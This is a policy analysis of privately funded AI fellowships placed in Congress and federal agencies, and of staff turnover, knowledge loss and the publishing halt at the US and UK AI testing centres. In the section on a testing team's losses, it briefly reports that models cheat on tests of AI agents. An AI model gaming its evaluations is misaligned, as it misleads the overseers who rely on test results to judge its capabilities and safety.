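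Enforcement is weak too. The House Ethics Committee concedes that House rules technically can't be enforced against people who are not House employees, which includes fellows. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that some congressional fellows had worked on issues directly related to the groups paying them, according to its *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. The House kept no records on fellows when POGO called for new safeguards.

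The Senate requires more. Under its rules (*United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*), a supervisor must report on anyone who serves for more than four weeks on outside pay. The reports are due when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves. According to POGO, they must state who pays the person and how much. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) tells offices to file them with the Senate's Office of Public Records. Fellows paid above a threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must also disclose their own finances. Most Horizon fellows fell below it, with a base salary of $105,000 in 2023.

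Agencies usually bring in these researchers on an IPA assignment, and the foundation's money reaches the researcher through the organisation that lends them. The agreement names that organisation but need not name the foundation, and no general rule requires the agency to publish the agreement. The House manual allows fellows under the House's own exception for educational programmes, although Politico wrote that the IPA also covers fellows on Capitol Hill.

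### Politico's account of Horizon

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced the fellowship to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival.

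Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship under its own name in 2021 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first class. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran it, had no experience running a nonprofit and no legal entity to receive the money. Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had agreed to incubate the project until it could become independent. The project became Horizon in 2022.

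Politico found fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. Others had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

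The funder, Open Philanthropy, had extensive ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the grant-maker's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Zwetsloot had also worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that a licensing system would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funders had a stake.

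Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated the funders and argued that strict rules would burden the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Under that promise he would not gain personally, but the foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose, possibly including to fellowships.

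The host offices said they were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little involvement in AI policy. A Senate Commerce aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

### Facts and inferences

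Newsletters and later articles often mixed Politico's facts with the critics' fears. Fortune (2023), for example, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". But Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, though their funding was harder for outsiders to trace.

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy created and first funded the programme | Its 2021 advertisement and Zwetsloot's own account | Nothing important |
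| The programme sought people who shared the funder's interests | The advertisement and other early documents | How much this affected who got in |
| Fellows worked for people writing AI laws | Politico's list and the offices' replies | Which provisions the fellows worked on |
| Fellows turned Congress towards long-term risks | Critics' opinions and the timing | A hearing or bill that would have been different without a fellow |
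| AI companies benefited | Financial and personal ties | A decision that helped a company and that a fellow had changed |

The evidence on selection is stronger than Horizon's replies suggest. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that the programme was for people with an interest in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies, or with relevant experience or expertise. An account named Technology Policy Fellowship wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was "particularly excited" about fellows who shared the funder's long-term focus. A document from August 2022 had similar wording, though it also included a promise of ideological diversity. Horizon's fellowship page no longer had this language when Politico looked.

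Someone can be interested in long-term risks without believing they are large, so the denials of screening may be true. Still, an advertisement like this probably attracts more worried applicants than one for AI specialists in general.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy had not played an active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But according to the 2021 advertisement, extending a fellowship required the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. A fellow who hoped for a second year therefore had a reason to keep the funder happy, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy ever mentioned policy.

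The first class looks less like a takeover than Politico's headline implied. According to Open Philanthropy's list, ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to agencies and two to Congress. Only three of the five in government were AI fellows, and none of the five worked at a centre that tested AI models. One think-tank fellow had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which later helped hold a congressional briefing on the civil rights harms of existing AI.

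### Fellows paid by AI companies

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a programme with a more direct link to industry. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in Congress for about 50 years, had added six AI fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money.

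Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, suggested the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. He then asked friends at the companies for money, and the fellows were in Senate offices by October. AAAS said that the companies had no say in selecting or placing the fellows. Horizon gave $150,000, so AAAS's list of donors alone would not have shown where all the money originally came from.

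Heinrich and Rounds each had a fellow from this programme and another from Horizon. If both of a senator's fellows had worked on the same bill, an observer could not easily have told which funder, if either, had affected it.

TechCongress took a different approach. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had provided its first funding, but by 2023 it took no corporate donations and relied on charitable foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that applicants who wanted to work only on AI were a red flag. This wariness probably protects TechCongress from the charge that it promotes one cause, though it also makes the programme less useful to an office that needs an AI specialist.

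### Objections inside NIST

The dispute soon extended to the new AI Safety Institute at NIST. On 14 December 2023, Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plan to work with the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that they complained that NIST had not been open about its research grants and had not announced a competition for them. The complaint about competition would have been reasonable regardless of who funded RAND.

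In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Its anonymous sources said staff feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and that the Commerce Department had rushed his hiring. The department named him head of AI safety in April. No wave of resignations became public, and he was still at the centre two years later.

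The dispute over Christiano, a government employee, was about his convictions rather than a funded placement. Rules on outside pay don't cover convictions, and they couldn't, since almost everyone qualified to lead such work has a view on how dangerous AI is. NIST could have answered the complaint about haste by telling staff how it had chosen him and who would review his team's results. The published account relies on a few anonymous sources, so it doesn't show how many colleagues shared the objection.

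### Attacks from the right

In 2023 many critics feared that Horizon's fellows would help AI companies. By autumn 2025 conservative critics were objecting instead to the fellows' links to controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* drew this connection, and two of Horizon's own profiles described work on the controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, had introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

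Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. Even if the fellow did help, Banks could have supported export controls anyway, since national security hawks also favour them, as the newspaper noted. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which does not suggest a programme for one party.

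Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but the criticism continued. In September 2026 Pentagon officials attacked the wider effective altruism movement, and the department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described such attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation. A fellow's funding can now cause political trouble for the host office, however good the fellow's work is.

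Horizon's connections are more mixed than these attacks imply. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists Michael Kratsios as a Horizon board member. He later ran the White House science office under President Trump.

### Horizon's money since 2023

Horizon has found more donors but has relied heavily on its first ones. US tax filings show that 11 funders gave Horizon $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to the grants database Grantable. The largest, $11.8 million or about 39% of the total, came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

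Their real share could be higher or lower. Horizon has received millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where donors recommend grants from accounts they have already paid into. The filings name the foundation but not the donors. Comparing grants with contributions year by year can also be misleading. Horizon reported only $3.9 million in contributions for 2023, the year of the $11.8 million grant, perhaps because it had already counted a multi-year pledge as income.

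Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Horizon also accepts no corporate or government money, according to a June 2026 profile on the fundraising site fundsforNGOs. These policies would exclude a chip company that wanted looser export rules but would allow donations from a foundation that simply wanted more people in government who understood catastrophic risks, which is the kind of donor critics worry about.

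Horizon is also placing people in agencies faster. Its new AI Rapid Response Fellowship puts experienced professionals in executive branch offices "as soon as possible", according to a notice Binghamton University published in July 2026. These fellows could end up much closer to model testing than most of the first class did.

### Do funders choose which views enter government?

Donors can affect policy by choosing which subjects to fund and who enters the pool, even if they never instruct a fellow. A foundation that pays for AI and biosecurity fellows gives Congress more staff time for those subjects than for housing, whatever the fellows believe. An observer quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

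Neither side has much evidence about the fellows' views. Someone close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a few dissenters don't show that the group is balanced. An independent researcher could survey all finalists about AI risks before Horizon chose among them, then compare the answers of those it accepted with those it rejected. Comparing the finalists with AI specialists in general would show whether the advertising had already narrowed the range of views.

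To test whether fellows affect decisions, researchers could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Horizon says that most of its fellows receive several offers, so some offices miss out. If the share of AI hearing questions about catastrophic risks rose from 20% to 40% in offices that got a fellow, and from 20% to 35% in offices that missed out, the fellows' estimated effect would be five percentage points, not 20. Researchers would need many offices, because the fellows' own choices between offers could also explain a small difference.

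Anyone examining a testing team should look at its test plan. If the team added tests for biological weapons risks and dropped tests for discrimination soon after a fellow arrived, the manager should be able to show who proposed the change and why.

### Do offices really direct their fellows?

This defence has a good deal of support. Offices interview the fellows and can refuse them, supervisors assign the work, and senators decide what legislation to introduce. Fellows also choose which hosts to approach, so a funder can't simply send someone to a particular committee.

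But supervision works less well when the supervisor knows little about the subject, and offices usually want a fellow because their staff lack that knowledge. An aide who has never trained a model can reject a fellow's proposal but may not notice an option that the fellow left out. This is true of any expert, including a permanent employee, but with a funded fellow, an outside organisation has helped decide which experts the office can choose from.

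Drafts and emails would be the best evidence, because they could show who first suggested a clause, whether a supervisor changed it, and whom else the office consulted. Outsiders rarely see such records from Congress, which is exempt from freedom of information law. Agencies are subject to that law, so a testing centre that keeps a record of its decisions could let outsiders check this defence.

### Is Horizon like the older science fellowships?

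Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed to AAAS and TechCongress, and the 2021 advertisement described those programmes as models. The programme it advertised does work in much the same way as those two.

AAAS and Horizon differ mainly in their funding and range of subjects. AAAS placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in 2023, in addition to the six AI fellows. The federal government, science foundations and nonprofits paid for most of the main programme, so the range of fellows would change little if a single donor lost interest. Horizon began with one funder and concentrated on two technologies that this funder considered especially dangerous.

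The comparison shows that the arrangement is normal, but POGO found conflicts of interest among other congressional fellows too, so the practice's long history doesn't prove it is safe. Researchers could use the Senate's reports to match who paid each fellow with the subjects the fellow worked on. The comparison would be much more convincing if Horizon fellows worked on their funder's priorities no more often than other fellows did. The House lacks the records for a similar study.

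### Would Congress otherwise depend on lobbyists?

Moore founded TechCongress after working as a congressional aide on a cybersecurity bill. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he went to a large technology company. Technology companies are still eager to answer such questions. Shaw reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

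The companies also have more money. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to figures in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. That is almost five times Horizon's average annual grants from 2022 to 2024, although the lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

Publicly funded experts are an alternative to both philanthropically funded placements and lobbyists. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports, until it closed the office in the 1990s. The office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. The Government Accountability Office already has a science and technology team of more than 100 people.

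Individual members of Congress can also hire. Representative Nathaniel Moran is recruiting a fellow for his own staff to work solely on AI, and is apparently the first House member to do so (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*). Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships but asks why Congress relies on outsiders when it could hire the experts itself. The reason seems to be that members don't want voters to see them spending more on staff.

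The lobbyist argument is therefore good for a congressional office that can't pay a specialist this year, but weaker as a defence of the system. A researcher could test it by comparing how often offices with a fellow and similar offices without one met companies or copied their suggested wording. If offices with a fellow did both less often, that would suggest that fellows replace lobbyists.

A testing centre already has technical staff, so without a funded fellow, the post may go unfilled. But an ordinary Horizon fellow costs about $147,000 a year including the benefits payment, or 1.5% of the US centre's $10 million allocation. A centre that expects to need the fellow for several years could reasonably pay for the post itself.

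### A checklist for a host office

An office that decides to accept a funded fellow should settle five things before the fellow starts.

1. **Disclosure.** Publish the fellow's role, the organisation that pays, its main donors, the amount and the dates. House offices and agencies can do this voluntarily. If money came through a donor-advised fund, ask the nonprofit who recommended the grant, and state publicly if it won't answer.

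2. **Several funders.** Ask what share of the programme's money comes from its largest donor and whether the programme could continue without it. Five donors with the same priorities offer little protection, so an office with several fellows should also take them from different programmes.

3. **No contact between funder and fellow about the work.** The donor should receive no drafts, test results or progress reports, and should have no say in whether the fellowship continues. The nonprofit can ask about pay, training and welfare. Fellows may meet donors socially in a field this small, so the office should tell them to report any attempt to discuss their work.

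4. **Recusal.** List in writing the matters that the fellow must avoid, including grants to the donor's other beneficiaries and decisions about companies in which the donor has invested. The law on IPA assignments covers the lender's finances but may not reach a donor behind the lender. A testing team should close that gap itself. If a major donor owns part of Anthropic, the fellow should not judge Anthropic's models.

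5. **A plan to take over the salary.** Decide by the middle of the placement whether the office needs the post permanently. If it does, request the money and prepare an open competition, in which the fellow can apply without a guarantee of winning. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third could, so an office that waits until the last month will probably lose the person or have to ask the donor for another year.

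## Keeping staff and what they know

When a fellow or an employee leaves a testing team, the replacement starts without most of what that person knew. A small team may have only one person who fully understands a particular test. Better pay and longer contracts can slow ordinary departures, but they do little when a government removes people or breaks up their team, both of which have happened in the United States since 2025.

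### What a team loses

Testers learn from experience how a test can go wrong. One might know, for example, that a practice server sometimes crashes halfway through an attack, which makes a capable model look weak. Testers write some of this down. In December 2025 the US centre published an account of how models cheat on tests of AI agents, including lessons from its own work, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. But few people write up every small fault, so a newcomer may have to rediscover many of them.

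Company staff also need to trust the testers. NIST (2026) said in May that developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards. A testing agreement stays in force when a tester leaves, but the replacement may not know which engineer to call when the model stops responding. These relationships can survive considerable upheaval, though. The centre's links with OpenAI and Anthropic date from its time as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

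Old results matter because a test score means little without others to compare it with. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares this with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. A later tester who didn't know this might run a new American model with its safeguards on, get a lower score and wrongly conclude that it was less skilled.

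The centre also combines results from many tests into one score. Its method resembles one that exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves 20% of a set of equally hard tasks (odds of 1 to 4), a model 400 points higher would solve about 71% (odds of 10 to 4). Testers can put a new model on this scale only if they still have the tasks and the earlier results.

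Finally, the team loses the use of a departing tester's clearance. The tester can no longer do the team's classified work, and after two years away may need a new investigation to come back. The replacement may wait months for access to a classified network, and until then can't read any notes the tester left on it.

### Staff and directors at the US centre

The centre was little more than a year old when the second Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce in early 2025, so many of its staff were probably still on probation and easy to dismiss. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described reduced capacity at both the institute and NIST. It called the cuts at the institute less surprising than those at NIST, because the Biden administration had created the institute to pursue its own approach to AI. NIST lost staff while it was responsible for AI standards and much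 of the government's semiconductor programme.

There seems to be no public count of how many testers left in 2025 or why. Some federal employees lost their jobs, while others accepted deferred resignation, an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for some months. GAO collected workforce data from large federal agencies for the period when nearly everyone who took the offer left, but department-wide totals can't show what happened to a team of about 20.

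Changes in the centre's leadership are better documented. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 after Collin Burns was removed, and the Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning. Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to Mills. It had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press story on ABC News also reported an unspecified number of other departures from the centre.

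It is unclear whether Fall left voluntarily. An unnamed Commerce official told Mills that the appointment had always been temporary. In the August letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out. If the official was right, the department knew from April that it would need another director and still had nobody ready in July. A higher salary would not have kept Fall in the job on either account.

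In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the report, which relied on unnamed officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House official said the reason was coordination problems with Commerce. In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have been describing the same plan, but neither story confirms that the three had moved.

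Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Three people would be about one in seven of the staff the centre had in late 2025. The government would still have their knowledge, but their colleagues would have less access to it, and new testers would have fewer senior people to learn from.

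### The halt in publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The pause was meant to last while the government carried out an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

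The order moved an important part of the testing elsewhere, telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. These details come from *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the Office of Senator Ted Budd. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

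The halt was partial. CAISI and AISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, more than six weeks after the reported instruction. CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. Both models are Chinese, so the halt may have applied mainly to American ones. Khanna complained that even for Chinese models, CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, which it had been told to study under the president's AI Action Plan.

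Some classified testing was already under way or planned before the June order. The agreements with AI companies that NIST announced in May allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Yet in late November the centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still described its role as leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. CAISI was also missing from the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", a White House clearinghouse that coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

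When work moves to another group, the staff's knowledge may not move with it. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. That group would need CAISI's records and help to avoid repeating CAISI's mistakes. The administration has also cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

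Some secrecy is justified because a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepted this but argued that targeted measures could protect the dangerous details. It warned that without published findings, people may suspect that a company won approval through political favour. In August, a group of Democratic senators also asked the White House to explain how it assesses models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

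Cleared staff can go on learning from unpublished reports, but new recruits without clearances, university researchers and future employees still working elsewhere lose access. CAISSI could serve these groups by publishing the scores, methods and conditions of each test while keeping the dangerous tasks and transcripts secret.

### The AI Corps and AISI

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps grew to more than 30 of a planned 50 people, according to a March 2026 update to *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (2024) by BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. The update cites reports that the corps had effectively ceased to exist as a central unit and that many members had moved to other teams in the department. It is a secondary account and doesn't list who left, so it can't be used to calculate a reliable loss rate.

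About 10% of DHS employees left in 2025, according to a Federal News Network review cited in Axios' *Noem tightens her grip on DHS* (2026). At that rate, a corps of 30 would have lost three people. It could easily have lost more, because most people hired in the 2023–2025 talent surge seem to have left government quickly.

Reassigning staff does less damage than dismissing them. An AI Corps engineer who moves to the immigration service can still answer a former colleague's questions, but the engineer now has other work, and nobody maintains the methods the group shared. The department will have to rebuild its central AI team if it wants one again.

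AISI's turnover is harder to assess, because there seems to be no public figure for it. Growth in headcount doesn't show how many people left, since a unit that grows from 90 to 120 people in a year may have hired 30 and lost nobody, or hired 60 and lost 30. Judging by the institute's contracts, turnover could become high. If all 120 people in the research unit had 24-month appointments with evenly spread end dates, and none could extend or get another post there, about 60 would leave each year. The real number should be lower, since some posts are permanent and the regulator can grant extensions.

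AISI could settle the question by publishing each year how many technical staff left, how long they had served, and how many it employed on average. Separate figures for expired contracts and resignations would show whether its two-year limit or outside offers caused more departures.

### Has the US centre forgotten anything?

The public evidence shows changes of leadership, some departures and less publishing. The claim that the centre can no longer do tests it used to do is only an inference from the departures, and the Kimi K3 assessment gives some reason to doubt it.

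CAISI and AISI published that assessment a week after the model's release and three days after Fall's resignation became public. They could still run the tests and compare the results with those of earlier models, so the core of the technical team was evidently still working. Anthropic also said around this time that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards, according to the Daily Signal.

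This is only partly reassuring. AISI shared the Kimi K3 work, and its staff may have supplied skills that CAISI lacked. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on a single set of 41 tasks, fewer than for the other models, but the testers attributed this to how the developer hosted the model, which is unrelated to staff losses. A team can also complete one urgent evaluation while falling behind on less visible work, such as repairing old tests.

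A manager could check for lost knowledge by giving a recent recruit the records of an evaluation from a year ago and asking them to repeat it without help from the people who ran it. If the recruit can't get a similar result within two weeks, the team depends too much on someone's memory. The exercise would also show which instructions are missing while the people who could write them are still there.

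### Who left, and why

Exit figures are useful only if they are broken down by reason for leaving. A tester who joins an AI company for more money might have stayed for a raise or a more interesting project. Someone whose contract expired might have stayed if the agency had extended it in time. These are ordinary losses, and a manager can act to prevent most of them.

Better pay would not have prevented the 2025 dismissals, the break-up of the AI Corps or the removal of Burns. It could even make political removal more costly for recruits who gave up company shares to take a well-paid job with little protection. Deferred resignation falls between voluntary departure and dismissal, because employees chose to accept the offer but many may have feared dismissal if they refused.

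A centre that lost eight of its 20 people in a year might report 40% turnover, but that figure wouldn't show why they left. If six had taken better offers, the centre would have a strong case for higher pay, but if they had lost their jobs in a reorganisation, the money would be better spent on preserving the records and recruiting again. A short exit form could record whether the person's contract expired, they resigned, or the agency moved or dismissed them. Someone outside the person's management line should collect it, since people forced out by their boss are unlikely to say so on a form the boss will read.

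### An illustration with 20 posts

Even without dismissals, short terms use up a surprising amount of a team's capacity. Suppose a centre has 20 posts, everyone serves a full two-year term, each post then stays empty for five months, and new recruits are of limited use for their first six months. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from CAISSI, though five months is within LawAI's estimate for the faster federal hiring routes.

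Each post is filled for 24 months and then empty for five, and the person in it is fully useful for 18 of those 29 months. The centre's 20 posts therefore provide about 12 fully useful people on average (20 × 18 ÷ 29). With four-year terms, each person is fully useful for 42 months of a 53-month cycle, and the average rises to about 16.

| Case | Empty posts | New recruits of limited use | Fully useful people |
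|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year terms | 3.4 | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| Four-year terms | 1.9 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Two-year terms, posts refilled in two months | 1.5 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Two-year terms, recruits fully useful after three months | 3.4 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Two-year terms with both improvements | 1.5 | 2.3 | 16.2 |

Faster hiring and better training together achieve slightly more than doubling the term does, which is encouraging for a manager who can't offer four-year contracts. It is also easier to persuade a researcher to leave a company for two years than for four.

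Classified work makes the result worse. If recruits are of limited use for the eight months that a contractor's Top Secret clearance has recently taken on average, the two-year team has only 11 fully useful people. The June order lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. A recruit who arrives at the start of such a review will probably still be learning when it ends.

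The illustration leaves out early departures, which would lower the averages. It also treats new recruits as contributing nothing to the last column, although many could do useful open work from the first week. Longer terms have a drawback that the table can't show, which is that a specialist who left a company four years ago may know less about its current systems than one who left last year.

Mass dismissals do more harm than the same number of ordinary departures. If the government dismissed ten of 20 trained testers in one day, their replacements would take 11 months to become fully useful, under the same assumptions. The centre would lose 110 months of skilled work, or about nine years of one person's time. It would lose as many months if the ten left at different times over a year, but experienced colleagues would always be there to train the newcomers.

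### Permanent staff and staggered terms

A permanent core of staff is the most direct way to keep knowledge. If eight of the 20 people stayed for ten years on average and the other 12 served two-year terms, the centre would have about 15 fully useful people at a time, up from 12. The core should include somebody who can run each important test and someone who manages the agreements with companies.

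Permanent staff still need to keep up with the technology. They could spend some of their time on research, or work for a period at a university or an independent testing nonprofit. Permanent status offers limited protection from politics, as the losses among CISA's senior career officials show. It mainly helps reduce ordinary turnover, which will affect every testing team even under a government that supports its work.

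Staggering terms costs almost nothing. If all 20 people in the illustration started on the same day, the centre would have no fully useful staff for the first six months, 20 for the next 18, and no staff at all during the five months it took to refill the posts. The average would still be about 12, but the centre could hardly test anything for 11 of the 29 months. If five people started about every six months instead, the centre would always have some trained staff.

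AISI should check this now, because many of the 15 contracts on its regulator's 2025 list will end close together in 2027. It could ask for extensions of different lengths, such as six and 12 months, to spread out the departures.

### Handovers, software and records

A handover works best when the newcomer does the work and the departing tester watches. They could rerun one old evaluation together, go through its known faults and call each company contact. A month of overlap should be enough for much of this. Hiring takes five months, so the manager has to start about six months before the tester's term ends.

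One month of overlap costs about $16,400 for a researcher at the ordinary federal pay cap. A centre with 20 posts and two-year terms would need about ten overlaps a year, costing roughly $170,000, or 1.7% of CAISSI's $10 million allocation. The centre would also have to pay salaries for months when posts would otherwise have been empty, which would cost more. A handover doesn't help when staff are dismissed suddenly, because they may lose access to their computers within hours.

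That is the strongest argument for keeping the software and records up to date all year. For every test, the team should save the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the tools it could use, the limit on its output, the number of attempts and the scoring code. Testers should also record which runs they threw out and why. A second person should repeat a sample of the tests to check that a successor could follow the records without their author's help.

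LawAI recommends that federal agencies list their in-house AI security experts, including their technical skills and clearances. A testing team could also list which tests each person can run, then train a second person on those that only one person knows, before turning to other tests.

Sharing methods with other governments partly protects against the loss of experts. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes key practices and open questions for automated AI evaluations, as listed by a group of government bodies that the US centre founded in 2024. If one member loses its experts, the others still have the general method. They probably won't have the details of that member's private tests, and they can't hold its secret tasks without a separate agreement.

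Publication can preserve more of what staff know. The Kimi K3 assessment refers readers to earlier reports for the details of the scoring method, so a new employee could learn it from public documents. But an agency can take down what it has published, and Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Publishing jointly with a foreign partner is safer when both keep a copy, because the agency cannot remove the partner's.

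### Bringing former staff back

Former testers could return for an urgent evaluation or to fix a tool that nobody else understands. A right to return without another open competition would make this quicker. It would be most useful in the first two years after they leave, while their clearance can still be reused and they still remember the tests.

The former staff a centre most wants back may now work for the companies it tests, and conflict-of-interest rules would then keep them out of many evaluations. The centre could still ask them factual questions about their old work, such as why they excluded a run. Former staff who moved to universities would be easier to bring back for a full evaluation.

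In Britain, the exception for rehiring former civil servants does not cover the specialists AISI hired without open competition. The regulator could let AISI rehire someone for up to six months if they had already passed its technical interviews. This narrow change would not give anyone a permanent job without competition.

### A basis in law

Congress could also write the centre into law. Jay Obernolte's House bill, which the Science Committee approved on 25 June 2026, would do this and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call, Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported more than the proposed $20 million a year for the centre but wanted to settle the amount later to avoid endangering the bill.

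The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill since then. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine legal status for the centre with limits on state AI laws. That draft might get the centre into a larger deal, but a fight over state laws could also delay it.

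Legal status would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre or move all its work to another agency. A multi-year authorisation would help managers plan, although Congress would still have to provide the money each year. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave the centre "up to $10 million", so the centre could receive less.

A statute would protect the organisation better than its staff. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, and the administration still cut a third of its employees. To preserve knowledge, the law would need to do more than name the centre. It could require the centre to keep complete test records, publish unclassified summaries by a fixed deadline and tell Congress before moving senior technical staff. An administration could still remove a director it disliked, but the next director would inherit usable tests and at least some people who knew how to run them.
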